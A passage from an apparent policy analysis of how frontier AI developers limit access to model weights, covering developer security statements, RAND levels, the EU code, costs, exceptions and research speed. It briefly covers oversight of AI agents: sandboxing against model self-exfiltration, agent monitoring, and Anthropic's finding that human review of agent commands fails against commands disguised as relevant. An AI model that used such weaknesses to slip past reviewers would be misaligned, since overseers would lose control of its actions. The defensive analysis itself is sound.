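Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals. In its 19 October 2026 update, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027, to protect its weights and training against attack. By 1 January 2027, it wants to have central records of all its critical AI development activities. AI systems would search these records for suspicious behavior by people or agents. If the records include job identities, they could link a checkpoint read to the person who launched the job.

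Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an earlier list, includes a possible pilot that would have gone further. All interaction with the company's models, including internal research and training, would have used programming interfaces instead of raw weights, extending brokered inference to training. Anthropic began work on two other projects in April.

| Statement | Developer and date | Status | What it covers |
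|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by several people for storage with weights, and expiring grants | OpenAI, June 2024 | In force at that date | Mainly people |
| Outgoing connections only to approved addresses | OpenAI, June 2024 | In force at that date | Jobs |
| Stronger sandboxes for untrusted code | OpenAI, August 2026 | In force for some workloads, with others paused until they comply | Jobs |
| A second person's approval for access to weights | Anthropic, May 2025 | In force | Employees |
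| Hourly authentication for privileged cloud identities | Anthropic, February 2026 | In force | Not specified |
| Fewer accounts with standing access | Anthropic, August 2026 | In force, without figures | People and automated accounts |
| Controls against running agents with weaker protection | Anthropic, August 2026 | Planned, no date | Agents |
| Central records of critical development activities | Anthropic, October 2026 | Planned for January 2027 | People and agents |
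| Research and training without raw weights | Anthropic, February 2026 | Considered but not chosen | Jobs |

In these statements, neither company says how many people can reach its weights, directly or through a job. Neither commits to giving each job its own identity.

### RAND's security levels and other developers' frameworks

Developers often describe their security by the attackers it should withstand, and many use the five levels in RAND's report on protecting model weights.

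| Level | Attackers a developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable state organizations |
| SL5 | Those organizations' top-priority operations |

RAND recommends measures for each level, including the limits on copying weights and on raw access described earlier. But a developer can adopt a level as a target without publishing how it will meet it.

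Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommends higher RAND security levels as models gain more dangerous capabilities, up to SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. This is a general aim, addressed partly to the whole industry.

Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework commits the company to restricting access to a model if it reaches certain risk thresholds. At the "high" threshold, only a core research team may have access, and at the "critical" threshold, only a small number of experts. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 claims that the company's security is already good enough to stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing its critical model information.

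These statements describe results, and in those versions the three companies do not explain how training jobs get their permissions, what internal agents may reach or how many people can read the weights. Later versions or other documents may be more specific. The size of Meta's "core research team" also depends on whether Meta counts the people on an access list or everyone whose jobs can open the files. In the laboratory with 600 researchers, an access list of 15 would look like a core team even if everyone's jobs could open the files.

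According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic recommends that AI developers protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and it names RAND's SL4. But Anthropic's own ASL-3 measures still don't cover sophisticated insiders.

### What the EU asks for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

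Signatories have to include insider threats in their security planning. Under the code's appendix on security, they run background checks on employees and contractors who have access to unreleased weights or "might reasonably obtain" such access. They also keep a register of every place they store weights, and sandbox models to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out. A company may use different measures if they achieve the same objectives.

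Signatories authorize only the software and people that need the weights, and audit those authorizations at least every six months. They also limit how many people can reach the weights through interfaces that lack extra protection. A developer whose shared identity lets every job open a checkpoint would struggle to meet these terms, because most of the software those jobs run doesn't need the weights. Its background checks should arguably cover all 600 researchers in the example, since any of them might reasonably obtain access by submitting a job.

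The public sees only part of how developers apply the code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes the company's safety and security framework and also serves as its framework under California law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models, and to fine them. The Commission would learn the most about inherited privilege by requesting a list of every account that can read frontier weights and everyone who can run code under each account.

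### The costs that developers have reported

Developers have published a few figures on the cost of security, but almost none on the cost of narrowing what jobs can reach.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that meeting its new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". After the July incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could resume.

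Many of OpenAI's delays came from repairing a system in a hurry. A developer that built the same limits before an incident could move its jobs gradually and keep the old arrangement running in the meantime. Under normal conditions, narrow permissions would therefore probably slow research less than they did at OpenAI, though its delays show how disruptive it can be to postpone these limits.

OpenAI's most precise figure is for its new monitoring system, which examines models' internal activity and actions. OpenAI estimates that the system uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the inference it monitors, or about 200 additional GPUs for every 1,000 running monitored models. This overhead varies a lot between workloads. A credential service handles only occasional short requests, so it needs far less computing power.

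By Anthropic's count, 5.2 percent of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks in May 2025, just above the low end of the 5 to 10 percent it had expected. In the spring of 2026, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training for similar work. Product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous work.

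If each of the 150 engineers spent ten weeks on this, the total would be about 29 person-years. But Anthropic doesn't separate the hours spent on access to weights from the rest, and its reassigned engineers also worked on problems unrelated to research jobs.

Anthropic has also tried to measure directly how much productivity its research would lose under extreme security practices. It built prototype environments with those practices and ran its own workloads in them. In October 2026 it reported that it had broadly met the project's goals, but it didn't publish a figure for the loss. In May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to put inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". It may now expect isolation to reduce productivity less than it did in May, at least for inference.

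### Failed jobs and permanent exceptions

Neither company's statements include the number of jobs that fail for lack of a permission, or the time researchers spend waiting for access. The hypothetical cluster starts 2,160 jobs a day. If 1 percent of them fail for lack of a permission and each failure takes half an hour to fix, researchers lose about 11 hours a day in total, or roughly one minute per researcher.

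One large failure can cost more than all of these. A job that runs for ten hours on 512 GPUs and then can't save its results wastes about $10,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. The platform can prevent most such losses by having each job test its access to its declared inputs and outputs in the first minute.

Researchers who can't wait for a proper fix usually ask for an exception. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that exceptions were sometimes "vital" for research. In 2025, Anthropic planned to reduce its exceptions and track whether staff resolved them on time, which suggests some had stayed open too long.

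Exceptions accumulate even if a team closes most of them. A team that grants five a month and closes four will have 24 open after two years, each one a standing privilege that somebody once had a good reason to grant. If exceptions expire after 30 days, only about five will be open at any time. But an expired exception can stop a job that still depends on it, so the platform should warn the job's owner a few days in advance. People may also renew exceptions out of habit, and then expiry would do little to reduce the number open.

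### The argument over research speed

Researchers who want open internal access have a serious argument. Waiting for permission wastes their time and GPU time, as it does with notebooks and live debugging, and an hour's delay may also make a researcher lose an idea. OpenAI accepted part of this argument in 2024, when it wrote that researchers must have enough access to be productive.

Restricting access to new models could also hinder safety research. Anthropic uses interpretability when it assesses a new model, and has included the resulting evidence in all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. It also warned in its earlier goals that applying these techniques to a new frontier model may take longer than the time available before the model's first release. If safety researchers had to wait two weeks for access, some of their results would arrive after the release.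 If very few people had access, a model's own training team might be the only people able to examine it closely.

These arguments are strongest against slow approval, and a developer can make access narrow without making it slow. When an employee searched for a resource, OpenAI's AccessManager used GPT-4 to suggest roles, which humans still checked, to keep people from defaulting to broad ones. A job platform could draft a job's declaration from its configuration within seconds. A person would have to decide on a request only if it was unusual or involved a frontier checkpoint.

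Adding more human approvals could easily be worse than automating most of them. Anthropic's employees review many of the commands its coding agents want to run, but Anthropic found this review weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. It suspects people had become less careful because nearly every command they saw was harmless. The same could happen to colleagues who approve checkpoint requests.

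Automated role selection may give a job too much access, and a researcher in a hurry is unlikely to complain about that, so the ceiling for each job type still has to limit what the platform can grant. Automation also works better for repeated jobs with known inputs than for notebooks and emergency debugging, where the case for open access is strongest.

But only nine of the 2,160 daily jobs in the example need frontier weights, so the other 2,151 could lose checkpoint access without slowing down. A well-run inference service could also give many safety researchers results sooner than an approval process for raw weights would. The remaining disagreement is about a fairly small group of researchers and engineers who need the weight files, often urgently.

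A developer could measure how much narrowing access would slow that group down by comparing completed experiments, failed jobs and waiting times before and after a change in permissions. Anthropic's prototype environments may already have produced some of that data.
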